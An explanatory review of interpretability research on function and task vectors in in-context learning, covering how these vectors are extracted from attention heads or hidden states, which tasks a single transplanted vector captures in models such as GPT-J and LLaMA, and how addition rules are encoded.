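# Which in-context tasks can be captured by a single function vector, and which cannot

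## What is a function vector, and how is it tested?

In-context learning (ICL) is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, given the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →", a capable model will continue with "light". The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer from the three pairs that it should give opposites. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang et al., 2025) introduces the subject with this prompt.

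Each pair is a demonstration, and "dark" is the query, the new input that needs an answer. A prompt with demonstrations is a few-shot prompt. "Dark →" by itself is a zero-shot prompt, and nothing in it indicates whether the user wants an opposite or, say, a French translation.

Two research teams independently found that a model often condenses the demonstrations into a single internal vector. When they inserted this vector into a zero-shot prompt, which contains no demonstrations, the model often performed the task. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) used a whole internal state of the model and called it a task vector. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) built a vector from the outputs of a few components and called it a function vector (FV). Inserting either kind of vector into a different prompt is called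 a transplant.

Transplants work well for many tasks with one-word answers, such as antonyms and capitals. They work less well, or fail, for tasks that run in two directions at once, have several parts or need long structured outputs. Both teams tested only open-weight models, whose internals anyone can read and alter, with 2.8 billion to 70 billion parameters.

### Layers, hidden states and attention heads

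A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, we treat each word and each arrow in the antonym prompt as one token. The model then processes the tokens through a stack of layers, and at each layer it has one vector for each token, called the token's hidden state. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that both teams used, has 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

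The model predicts the answer at the final arrow, the one after "dark". It turns that arrow's hidden state at the last layer into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a good model gives "light" the highest. Whatever the demonstrations reveal about the task therefore has to reach the final arrow. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-J has 16 of them in each layer, 448 in all. The other main component of a layer, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on each token separately.

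Each layer adds to what it receives. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the hidden state of the last token at layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the multilayer perceptron and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head *j* at that layer. A head's output, written this way, has the same length as a hidden state. Researchers can thus add up the outputs of several heads and put the sum back into the model as if one more head had produced it. Adding heads from different layers takes a further assumption, that nearby layers use their 4,096 numbers in roughly the same way. In its defence Todd and colleagues cite an earlier finding that swapping two adjacent layers of a transformer changes little.

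### Replacing the hidden state of the last arrow

Hendel and colleagues start from a hypothesis about how ICL divides its labour. Write *S* for the demonstrations, *x* for the query and *T* for the model. Their claim is that

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

One part of the computation, $\mathcal{A}$, turns the demonstrations into a vector θ that does not depend on the query, and another part, *f*, applies θ to the query without using the demonstrations again. Nothing enforces this separation in an ordinary run. The heads that build the final arrow's hidden state can use both the demonstrations and the query "dark", so that state may mix information about the task and the query. Later layers can also still read "hot → cold" directly.

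The experiment blocks both routes. To keep the real query out of the vector, the researchers run the demonstrations with a dummy query, such as "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, plum →". At some layer *L*, they copy the hidden state of the last arrow, and this copy is the task vector. Then they run the model on "dark →" alone and replace the arrow's hidden state at layer *L* with the task vector. The layers above *L* run as usual. Attention heads in those layers can still read "dark", which is one token back, but the prompt contains no demonstrations. If the model outputs "light", the vector must have carried the task. The researchers also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy query, but performance was poor.

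The experimenter chooses the layer *L*. Hendel and colleagues tried different layers on a development set, which is a set of examples reserved for tuning, and used the best one. In all seven of their models, accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate depth. They then compared accuracy on 18 tasks with the demonstrations present, with the bare query, and with the bare query plus the vector. For antonyms in Meta's LLaMA 13B, the accuracies were 80%, 19% and 74%, respectively.

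Two further checks test whether the vector represents the task. First, the team made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. Second, they gave the model demonstrations of one task and a vector from a conflicting task. When the demonstrations turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task that turned them into "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In the two other pairs of conflicting tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The vector thus mostly overrides demonstrations in the prompt, though the team tried only three pairs.

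In work on model editing, "task vector" already meant a direction in the space of a model's weights, which one adds to the weights to change the model's behavior. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors are hidden states, and they leave the weights unchanged.

### Summing the outputs of a few attention heads

Todd and colleagues first tried a cruder version of the same idea. They averaged the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts and added the average to the hidden state in a zero-shot prompt. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The result suggested that the hidden state contains the task along with much other information, so they looked for the components that put the task there. They searched only attention heads, because heads carry information from the demonstrations to the final token.

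Their procedure begins with correct prompts. For each task *t* they take 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, in which "Q:" precedes every input and "A:" every output, and they keep to prompts where the model ranks the right answer first. For every head they record the output at the last token and average it over the prompts:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

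Averaging over prompts with different queries should mostly remove whatever a head contributes about "dark" or any other single word, which is also the purpose of the dummy query.

Next they spoil the demonstrations by shuffling the outputs. The antonym prompt becomes something like "hot → night, up → cold, day → down, dark →". The format is intact, and so is the stock of answer words, but the pairs no longer follow a rule, and the model gives "light" a lower probability. The researchers now run this shuffled prompt again with one change. They replace the output of one head with that head's average from the correct antonym prompts. The rise in the probability of the right answer *y* is the head's causal indirect effect:

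$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model assigns to *y*. In an invented example, "light" has a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.25 after the replacement, so the head's effect on that prompt is 0.15.

One prompt proves little, so the team repeats the measurement on 25 shuffled prompts per task and averages over prompts and then over tasks. The outcome is the average indirect effect:

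$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{25\,|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \; \sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)$$

For GPT-J the set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$ has 18 members. All are abstractive, which means that the answer does not appear in the prompt and the model has to supply it, as with a capital city. (In an extractive task the answer is in the prompt and the model has to pick it out.) The researchers rank the heads by this average and keep the top ones as the set $\mathcal{A}$. In GPT-J they keep ten of the 448, because for most tasks more heads brought little further gain, although some tasks did go on improving. In larger models they keep more, up to 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The function vector for task *t* is the sum of the chosen heads' averages:

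$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The ranking pools all the tasks, so the antonym and capitals vectors come from the same ten heads and differ only in those heads' outputs. This method would produce a poor vector for a task that relied on other heads, even if the model represented that task compactly elsewhere.

To test the vector, the researchers add it to the last token's hidden state, $h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$, about a third of the way through the layers (layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in the largest Llama 2). They use both zero-shot and shuffled prompts. The shuffled test is much easier. Over six representative tasks, GPT-J without the vector scores 39.1% on it, against 5.5% zero-shot, presumably because even wrong demonstrations show what kind of word should come next. Adding the function vector raises the zero-shot score to 57.5%, while adding the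 plain average of the hidden state raises it only to 9.5%. This is a strong argument for singling out the heads, but a weaker one against the method of Hendel and colleagues, who overwrite the hidden state and pick the best layer to do it in.

Later work supports this choice of heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that disabling the function-vector heads in Pythia 6.9B, another open model, significantly reduced accuracy during ordinary few-shot prompting. Disabling the induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, reduced accuracy little more than disabling heads at random. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* provides evidence on how the vector builds up. It reports that in simple few-shot tasks, the model's representation of the task is roughly the sum of small signals from each demonstration, with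 more weight on the demonstrations that make the task clear. This fits Todd and colleagues' observation that their top heads attend most strongly to the outputs in the demonstrations, which are "cold", "down" and "night" in the running example.

### What counts as a correct answer

The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model gives the correct token the highest probability. Hendel and colleagues use only tasks with single-token answers. Todd and colleagues allow longer answers but check only the first token, so if the tokenizer splits the name of a capital into three pieces, only the first piece is scored. An accuracy of 80% then means that the model started its answer correctly 80% of the time. That is the same as getting the whole answer right when the answer is a single token such as "light", but the two measures would differ greatly for a sentence or a table.

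The main exception is a test in running text, in which Todd and colleagues insert a word into a sentence such as 'The word "x", means' and add the antonym vector at the last token of the prompt and at every later prediction. The model then generates five tokens, which they search for the right antonym.

In their main results, Todd and colleagues test only on queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations. If GPT-J cannot give the opposite of a word after ten examples, they exclude that word. The reported accuracy therefore covers only queries the model can already answer by ICL, which limits what one can conclude about tasks in general. They also published unfiltered results for GPT-J, which were only slightly lower on a few tasks.

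### Recovery

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across papers, because models differ both in how well they do with demonstrations and in how often they hit on the answer without any. The comparisons below therefore use a common measure, recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the vector} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}{\text{few-shot accuracy} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}$$

We calculated recovery from the published accuracies, and neither team reports it. A recovery of 0 means the vector did not help, and 1 means it helped as much as the demonstrations. Recovery is negative when the vector makes things worse and above 1 when it helps more than the demonstrations.

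Dong and colleagues give the figures for a worked example. They ran LLaMA 13B on four knowledge tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a person's native language, and transplanted the hidden state of the last arrow much as Hendel and colleagues had done. Zero-shot accuracy was 6.9%. With the vector it rose to 68.8%, and with four demonstrations in the prompt and no vector it was 84.8%. Hence

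$$\frac{68.8 - 6.9}{84.8 - 6.9} = \frac{61.9}{77.9} \approx 0.79$$

The vector closed about four fifths of the gap.

This figure compares a vector built from prompts with ten demonstrations to a few-shot score from prompts with only four. Dong and colleagues also report the vector's accuracy at its best layer and mention no separate development set for choosing that layer, which probably inflates the accuracy slightly. The choice of few-shot score matters more. With one demonstration the model reached 69.5%, and recovery measured against that score would be 0.99, so any recovery figure should be reported with the number of demonstrations used.

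The ratio is also unstable when the model hardly needs demonstrations. In one task from Hendel and colleagues, the model must give the first letter in a list. LLaMA 30B scored 96% zero-shot, 98% with the vector and 100% with demonstrations, a recovery of only 0.5. On antonyms, LLaMA 7B scored 33% zero-shot, 74% with the vector and 70% with demonstrations, a recovery of 1.1. Small test sets can easily produce an excess of that size, so it is weak evidence that the vector works better than demonstrations.

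Recovery also does not correct for guessing. Suppose the task is to label film reviews "positive" or "negative". Without demonstrations, a model may score close to zero because nothing in the prompt tells it to answer with one of these two words. A vector that limited the model to those words, without helping it judge the reviews, would raise accuracy to around 50%, and recovery would look respectable. For tasks with few possible answers, papers therefore need to report raw accuracy alongside the recovery ratio.

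Todd and colleagues keep only the queries that the model answers correctly with a ten-shot prompt. Ten-shot accuracy is therefore 100% by construction, and the denominator of the recovery score is 100% minus the zero-shot accuracy. Over the six representative tasks, GPT-J averages 5.5% without the vector and 57.5% with it, which gives a recovery of 0.55.

### What "compact" means

Researchers call function vectors compact representations of a task, meaning that a single vector the size of one hidden state represents the task for every query. That is 4,096 numbers in GPT-J and 5,120 in LLaMA 13B. By comparison, a forty-token prompt produces more than a thousand hidden states in GPT-J, one per token at each of 28 layers. The researchers compute the function vector once and insert it unchanged before the model answers for "dark", "big" or any other word. A method that needed a new vector for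 each query, or a different one at each step of a long answer, would not show that the task as a whole has a compact representation in this sense.

A compact vector does not contain the task's answers, and 4,096 numbers are not a dictionary of opposites. On the account of Todd and colleagues it sets off a procedure that the model's later layers carry out. The obvious rival account is that the vector is a fixed shift in the space of word meanings, so that adding it to the vector for a word lands on the vector for the related word. For antonyms simple algebra rules this out. If a shift *v* takes "big" to "small", and the same *v* takes "small" to "big", then

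$$\text{big} + v = \text{small}, \qquad \text{small} + v = \text{big}$$

and adding the two equations gives 2*v* = 0. The shift would have to be zero, and "big" and "small" would have to be the same word. Yet the antonym function vector, one constant vector, produced the correct opposite in 48.2% of zero-shot prompts in GPT-J.

The effect of depth also suggests that a function vector does more than shift the output word. Function vectors work when researchers add them in the early and middle layers, but for abstractive tasks they do almost nothing near the end of the stack, where a plain shift should work at least as well as it does earlier. Todd and colleagues infer that the layers between the insertion point and the output process the vector nonlinearly, and that the model finds the answer there. What those layers compute is still unclear. Hendel and colleagues say one limit of their study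 is that they cannot explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

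## On which tasks does one transplanted vector work?

The clearest successes are tasks that pair one word with another, such as a country with its capital. Todd and colleagues report GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy with the function vector on six such tasks. The model named the right capital 83.2% of the time and capitalised a word correctly 70.5% of the time. It scored 48.2% on antonyms, 47.0% on plurals, 44.7% on English-to-French translation and 19.7% on the past tense. These scores average 52.2%, while their main comparison gives 57.5% for the same tasks, so a gap of a few points between two tasks means little, but the gap of more than sixty points between capitals and the past tense needs an explanation.

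The largest Llama 2 does much better. Its average on the six tasks rises from 8.2% to 83.8%, a recovery of 0.82, compared with 0.55 for GPT-J. Size alone can't explain the difference, because GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, reaches only 57.1%, no more than GPT-J with six billion. Llama 2 was also trained on more than four times as much text as either of them.

On 34 further tasks, the vector brought GPT-J to an average of 46.1% and the largest Llama 2 to 74.2%. With shuffled demonstrations in the prompt, the averages were 80.4% and 93.0%. The additional tasks are mixed, and most of those tested on GPT-J require the model to pick an item out of the prompt, so GPT-J's drop from 57.5% to 46.1% does not show that word-pair tasks get harder as more are added.

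### Four categories of task in seven models

Hendel and colleagues, who replace the hidden state instead of adding to it, found less variation between tasks. Their 18 tasks fall into four categories: operations on letters and lists; translation between English and French or Spanish; grammatical changes and antonyms; and factual knowledge. They tested three sizes of LLaMA, three of Pythia, and GPT-J. Across these models, the task vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy achieved with demonstrations, while the bare query reached only 10–20%.

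The following table averages their results for LLaMA 13B within each category.

| Category | Tasks | Bare query | With the vector | With demonstrations | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and lists | 6 | 20.0% | 82.0% | 89.3% | 0.89 |
| Factual knowledge | 4 | 7.5% | 76.0% | 84.5% | 0.89 |
| Grammar and antonyms | 4 | 11.0% | 88.5% | 90.5% | 0.97 |
| Translation | 4 | 18.5% | 69.5% | 81.5% | 0.81 |

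Most of the underlying accuracies move in steps of two points, which suggests about fifty test queries per task. Small differences in the last column are therefore noise. Still, no category fails, and translation scores lowest.

The past tense, by far the weakest of the six tasks in GPT-J, is one of the strongest here. LLaMA 13B gave the right form 100% of the time with the vector and 98% with demonstrations, and Pythia 6.9B scored 88% and 96%, so a single vector can clearly capture this task in some models. Two results from Todd and colleagues suggest that their low figure has more to do with the test than with the past tense. When they added each head's average output at that head's own layer, instead of adding the sum at one layer, GPT-J did better on the past tense (though worse on French). And when they inserted the past-tense vector into the sentence 'The word "x", means', the right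 verb appeared within five tokens 49.3% of the time, though part of the difference may be because this test accepts the answer anywhere in those five tokens.

For translation, success depends on the model and the direction. In the smallest Pythia, the vector raised Spanish-to-English accuracy from 8% to 76%, close to the 82% reached with demonstrations (a recovery of 0.92). For English to Spanish, it raised accuracy only from 10% to 26%, against 76% with demonstrations (a recovery of 0.24). In LLaMA 13B the gap is much smaller and reversed, with recoveries of 0.80 into English and 0.95 out of it, which suggests that translating out of English is not inherently hard to capture in one vector. Todd and colleagues also report low accuracy for their English-to-French vector in GPT-NeoX and in the largest Llama 2, where it still improved greatly on the zero-shot score.

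### Answers already in the prompt

For extractive tasks, Todd and colleagues built lists of three or five words and asked for the first, middle or last word, or for the only word in a given category, such as the one fruit among several animals. They also used sentences from a standard news dataset, each with exactly one person, place or organisation to extract. With the function vectors, GPT-J extracted the right item much more often than it did from the bare prompt.

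The ten heads that best restore antonyms and capitals also carry the instruction to pick a fruit out of a list, which makes this result stronger. The choice of layer matters less for extractive tasks than for abstractive ones. In GPT-J, the vectors for extractive tasks work about equally well at most layers, as one would expect if the model has little left to compute once it has located the word. In the largest Llama 2, though, accuracy on extractive tasks often drops sharply in the later layers.

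Guessing is a bigger concern for tasks that select an item from a list than for antonyms, because a vector that only made the model repeat a random word from a list of three would be right a third of the time. The averages for the 34 further tasks come without a matching baseline, so they can't rule this out. Hendel and colleagues do report a baseline for picking the last letter in a list. Accuracy with the bare query was at most 24% in any of their seven models, while accuracy with the vector was between 60% and 100%, well above chance for three-letter lists like the one in their example. The vector scored highest in LLaMA 7B and lowest in Pythia 6.9B, which are nearly the same size.

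There is less evidence on classification. Todd and colleagues include three such tasks in their collection: labelling sentences from film reviews "positive" or "negative", assigning news items to one of four topics, and giving the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They left out tasks on which the model, even with ten demonstrations, did no better than always giving the most common label. The sentiment vector had little effect in GPT-J, for reasons discussed in the last part of this section.

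### Why the vector is more than a fixed shift

The algebra that ruled out a constant shift for antonyms also covers any other task that eventually returns to its starting point. If a shift *v* takes each day of the week to the next, then seven shifts lead from Sunday back to Sunday:

$$\text{Sunday} + 7v = \text{Sunday}$$

so *v* = 0 and every day would have to be the same word. For months the equation is 12*v* = 0.

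Todd and colleagues tested a "next item" task and its reverse, "previous item", using days, months, letters and numbers. Given only "Sunday" or "December", GPT-J repeated the word. With the next-item vector it answered "Monday" and "January", and with the previous-item vector it answered "Saturday" and "November".

One might object that the algebra demands too much. To score a point, the shifted representation doesn't have to land exactly on "Monday", because "Monday" only has to beat every other word. But the conclusion survives this weaker requirement. Let $x_i$ be the model's representation of day *i*, and let $u_j$ be the vector that the model uses to score day *j* as an answer, so that the score is $u_j \cdot x_i$. If a constant shift *n* makes the next day beat the previous day whatever the query, then for every *i*

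$$u_{i+1} \cdot (x_i + n) > u_{i-1} \cdot (x_i + n)$$

Now add the seven inequalities together. On each side, *n* is multiplied by the sum of all seven scoring vectors, so its contribution cancels:

$$\sum_i u_{i+1} \cdot x_i > \sum_i u_{i-1} \cdot x_i$$

A second constant shift that gave the previous day the highest score would require the opposite inequality. So if the scores are linear in the shifted representation, no two constant shifts can perform both tasks for all seven days. GPT-J appears to do it with two constant vectors, so the layers in between must make the same vector's effect depend on the day. The published examples include only Sunday and Monday, so they don't prove that the vectors work for the whole week.

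Another simple account, that the vector just makes the task's usual answers more likely, has some support but doesn't fit every vector that works. Todd and colleagues decoded their vectors directly into probabilities over the vocabulary, as if each were a final hidden state. The capitals vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the past-tense vector gave past-tense verbs. Hendel and colleagues did the same with their task vectors. In LLaMA 13B, the French-to-English vector gave "English" and "translate" among its top twenty tokens, although neither word was in the prompt. But Todd and colleagues' English-to-French vector works even though it decodes to meaningless fragments.

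Todd and colleagues tested the account directly by optimising a new vector to give the same probabilities as the original for the original's top 100 tokens. In GPT-J, the rebuilt capitals vector scored 58.1%, against 83.2% for the original, and the rebuilt plurals vector scored 23.3%, against 47.0%. The other four fell to around 5%. A list of typical answers therefore explains much of the capitals vector's score but almost none of the antonyms vector's. Matching the whole vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens raised antonyms to 39.6% and French to 42.0%. These gains don't support the account, because a vector of 4,096 numbers can vary little once it has to reproduce 50,000 probabilities.

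For the query "South Africa", inserting the original vector raised the log-probability of "Pret", the beginning of "Pretoria", by 4.7 and that of "Johannes" by 4.2, among the largest gains for any word. "London", one of the words the vector itself decodes to, rose by only 1.3. The boost depends on the country in the prompt, which a fixed list of favoured cities can't explain.

### Where fixed shifts do work

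Language models nevertheless contain fixed shifts between words. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, decoded the hidden state at every layer while a model answered questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" In GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, the top word was "Poland" at layers 15 to 18. The output of the multilayer perceptron at layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw".

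They then tested whether this output would work as a general shift from countries to capitals. They took it from a single prompt and used it to replace the outputs of the perceptrons in layers 18 to 23 while the model processed "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The repetition makes the model predict "China", and nothing in the text suggests capitals. Across many countries, the replacement raised the capital from about tenth place to third in the model's ranking, and the capital came first 21.3% of the time. The right answer came first 53.5% of the time with a shift for uppercasing and 7.8% of the time with one for the past tense. In GPT-J, the uppercasing shift also worked well, but the other two had weaker effects.

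Unlike function vectors, these shifts come from multilayer perceptrons rather than attention heads, work in later layers rather than early ones, and play no apparent part when the answer is in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues tested the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on abstractive and extractive versions of a task about coloured objects, which differed only in whether the answer needed a capital letter. When they removed 24 of the perceptrons, accuracy fell by 73%, to 1%, on the abstractive version and by 17% on the extractive version.

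A plausible explanation of the findings is that the heads supply the instruction to name a capital, and a perceptron some layers later carries it out by adding the shift. Neither team tested this by inserting a function vector and checking whether the perceptrons then produce the corresponding shift.

The shifts also work on a narrower range of tasks. In six additional tasks, Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only where each input has a different answer. We would expect this, because one exact shift could take both France and Spain to Europe only if the two countries had the same representation. Task vectors don't have this limitation. Many places share a continent, but LLaMA 13B named a place's continent correctly 70% of the time with Hendel and colleagues' vector, compared with 1% on the bare query and 80% with demonstrations.

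### What one linear map can decode

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, allowed a more flexible operation. Instead of adding a constant to the hidden state *s* of a word or name, they multiplied it by a matrix and then added a constant:

$$R(s) = \beta W s + b$$

This is an affine map. Its input *s* is an intermediate-layer hidden state, for example that of "Miles Davis", and its output should approximate the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". To find the map's matrix *W*, the researchers measured how small changes in *s* change the final state and averaged these measurements over eight examples of the relation. The averaged *W* underestimated the changes in the final state, so they multiplied it by a constant β, which is 2.25 in GPT-J.

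An affine map can do things that a fixed shift can't. For example, it can swap "big" and "small", because *R*(*s*) = big + small − *s* takes each word to the other. But for GPT-J the matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, almost 17 million, and each relation needs its own matrix, so an affine map isn't a compact vector in the sense used here. It does show how simple the final step of a task is once the model has represented the input word.

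The team tested 47 relations, using only examples that the model itself answered correctly, and measured how often the map's top token matched the model's. In GPT-J, the two matched more than 60% of the time for almost half of the relations. Agreement was 98% for comparative adjectives, 95% for the past tense, 88% for capitals and 69% for antonyms, but 6% for company chief executives and 7% for people's fathers. A map that only adds a constant, with no matrix, did worse across all types of relation.

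Hernandez and colleagues suggest that relations fail when the possible answers are names from a very large set. Their data include 968 different fathers and 287 different chief executives, but only 24 capitals. Set size can't be the whole explanation, however, because the map for antonyms scores 69% with 95 different answers, while the map from a Pokémon to the one it evolves into scores only 15% with 44.

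The next table shows results for the three methods. Each column measures something different, so values cannot be compared across columns. The first column gives zero-shot accuracy, the second gives the share of nonsense prompts in which the right answer came first, and the third gives the map's agreement with the model's own correct answers.

| Task | Function vector (GPT-J) | Fixed shift (GPT2-Medium) | Affine map (GPT-J) |
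|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 21.3% | 88% |
| Capitalising a word | 70.5% | 53.5% | not tested |
| Antonyms | 48.2% | not tested | 69% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 7.8% | 95% |

In GPT-J, a single affine map reproduces nearly all of the model's past-tense answers, but the function vector rarely gets the model to produce them. A relation can be simple to compute and still hard to trigger with a function vector, so a low score is poor evidence that the task is complicated.

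### Four weak cases in GPT-J

Todd and colleagues name four tasks on which the function vector had little effect in GPT-J, whichever layer they added it to: lowercasing a capitalised word, naming an athlete's sport, giving a synonym, and labelling a sentence's sentiment. All four look as easy as the tasks on which the vector works, and GPT-J performs them adequately when given demonstrations.

For synonyms, the scoring may be part of the problem. Only one answer per word is accepted, such as "fiery" for "spirited", but most words have several good synonyms, so a vector could lead the model to one of the others and earn no credit. In translation, the expected French word for "advertisement" was "publicité", but the vector mainly promoted the beginnings of "annonce", which is also correct. However, antonyms have the same difficulty, and their vector reached 48.2%. The explanation also can't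 apply to lowercasing, where only one answer is correct.

GPT-J's tendency to repeat a bare query, such as answering "Table" with "Table", does not seem enough to explain why lowercasing fails. The capitalising vector has to overcome the same tendency when the query is "table", and it works 70.5% of the time. The next-item vector also overcomes it when it turns "Sunday" into "Monday".

Results from the other teams suggest that the difficulty lies with GPT-J. Hendel and colleagues, who tested single letters, also found lowercasing weak in this model, with 46% accuracy using their vector and 100% using demonstrations. In their six other models, accuracy with the vector ranged from 74% to 100%. Merullo and colleagues lowercased capitalised words in GPT2-Medium by subtracting the uppercasing shift. Lowercasing therefore has a workable vector in several models, and neither copying nor the task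 itself explains why GPT-J's vector works poorly.

To be useful, a sentiment vector must carry the answer labels, because only the demonstrations establish that the model should respond to a sentence like "An extremely unpleasant film" with "positive" or "negative". The vector does carry them, since its top decoded tokens are "positive" and "negative". The top decoded tokens of the sport vector are "basketball", "football" and "soccer".

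It's also unlikely that the answer is missing from the model's representation of the input. Hernandez and colleagues' affine map for an athlete's sport matched GPT-J's output 76% of the time, and Todd and colleagues took their sport data from the same collection. The map for sentiment matched 63% of the time, but it was for single words, so it is weaker evidence about whole sentences.

The vector for naming a sport may still have failed because of the choice of heads. It sums the outputs of ten heads that all the tasks share, so if naming a sport depends on other heads, the vector would lack part of the instruction. Todd and colleagues' breakdown by task is some evidence against this, since much the same heads mattered for most tasks. Hendel and colleagues' method uses a whole hidden state, so it involves no choice of heads. With it, GPT-J gave a person's native language 82% of the time,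 up from 2% with the query alone. They didn't test sports, but the two tasks are so similar that their method might well work for sports too.

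## Do algorithmic tasks have a compact vector?

Papers call a task algorithmic when it applies a rule to symbols and needs no outside knowledge, such as capital cities or French vocabulary. These tasks differ greatly in how much computation they take. Giving the letter after "c" takes a single step. Adding 7 may also take a single step, but a vector for this task has to specify the number as well as the operation, since other tasks add different numbers. Adding 457 and 268 takes several steps, because the carry from one column affects the next. The carry is an intermediate result that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

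### Rules that take one step

Dong and colleagues tested six algorithmic tasks: giving the first or last item of a list, giving the next or previous letter of the alphabet, and changing a letter to upper or lower case. In LLaMA 13B, the vector raised average accuracy on these tasks from 15.6% to 86.2%, compared with 88.1% for four demonstrations. That is a recovery of 0.97, well above the 0.79 for their knowledge tasks. In Pythia 12B, the vector raised accuracy from 14.1% to 84.7%, slightly above the 82.7% for four demonstrations.

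But none of the six tasks requires much computation. The four letter tasks have at most 26 inputs each, so a model could have memorised the answers, just as it has memorised capital cities. The other two tasks, picking the first or last item, work for any list but only require finding a position. The high scores are therefore good evidence that a vector can trigger a familiar operation on letters, but only weak evidence that it can trigger a longer computation.

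### Adding a fixed number

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies thirty rules, each of which adds a constant *k*, from 1 to 30, to an input from 1 to 100. With *k* = 7, a prompt might read "12 → 19 # 30 → 37 # 47 →".

This is a stricter test than naming capitals, because "France →" already hints at the task, while "47 →" gives no clue to *k*. Without demonstrations or a vector, the model gives the same answer to "47 →" for every *k*, so it can be right for at most one of the thirty values, an average accuracy of at most 3.3%.

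Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-instruct, which has 1,024 attention heads and scored 87% with five demonstrations. The team built its vectors from the heads' average outputs, as Todd and colleagues had done, with a separate average for each *k*. But they chose the heads differently. They gave each head *h* a weight $c_h$ between 0 and 1, so that the vector for *k* was

$$v_k(c) = \sum_h c_h\, \bar a^{\,k}_h$$

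and then trained the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{k,x}\big[\ell(x,\, x+k;\, v_k(c))\big] + \lambda \sum_h c_h$$

The first term is large when the model, with the vector inserted, gives the right answer a low probability. The second term penalises every weight above zero, so heads that contribute little drop out. Training used 25 of the 30 values of *k*. On the other five, the weighted vectors scored 87%, compared with 92% for demonstrations, so the choice of heads also works for values not used in training.

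Only 33 heads ended up with a weight above 0.2, and adding up their average outputs gave 85%. The 33 heads with the highest average indirect effect, Todd and colleagues' criterion, gave only 31%, and the top ten gave 5%. The two sets of 33 share 13 heads. Someone using only the older criterion would have concluded that "add *k*" has no good function vector in this model.

The team suspected that many of the 33 heads only make the model answer with a number, so they replaced the outputs of 30 of them with averages over all values of *k*. This removes any information about the particular *k*. With only the other three heads still carrying that information, accuracy was 79%. Zero-shot accuracy can't exceed 3.3%, so its exact value barely affects recovery, which is about 0.9.

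The three heads also matter in ordinary prompting. Replacing their outputs with the all-*k* averages in prompts with five demonstrations lowered accuracy from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to three random heads from the other 30 almost never lowered it by more than a point. Still, 43% is far above the guessing limit, so the model must have other ways of passing *k* along.

### How the vector encodes the number

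Each head's output can vary in 128 dimensions, but Hu and colleagues found that six directions account for 97% of the variation among a head's thirty average outputs. Vectors restricted to these six directions per head still scored 76%.

Within this six-dimensional space, the researchers found directions along which a head's output rises and falls regularly as *k* increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. A coordinate with period 10 has the same value for 3, 13 and 23, so it can only encode the units digit. The coordinates with periods 25 and 50 change slowly and encode the rough size of *k*. When the researchers kept only the four directions with short periods, the model usually got the units digit right even when the whole answer was wrong. When they removed these four, the model often got the units digit wrong.

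A simplified example shows how later layers could use such a code. Suppose the query is 27 and the vector encodes *k* = 8. On a dial with ten positions, each unit is 36°, so 8 sits at 288° and the 7 of 27 sits at 252°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, or position 5, so the units digit of the answer is 5. On a dial with fifty positions, each unit is 7.2°, so 27 sits at 194.4° and 8 at 57.6°. Their sum, 252°, is position 35. Because the first dial gives the units digit, a rough reading of the second, such as "somewhere in the thirties", is enough to pick 35 over 25 or 45.

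Adding angles is not the same as adding vectors. If the model represents 8 and 7 as arrows of equal length at 288° and 252°, the sum of the two arrows points halfway between them, at 270°, which is position 7.5. Getting to 180° takes products of coordinates, as in

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

Inserting the vector only adds it to the hidden state, so under this explanation the later layers have to combine *k* with the query nonlinearly.

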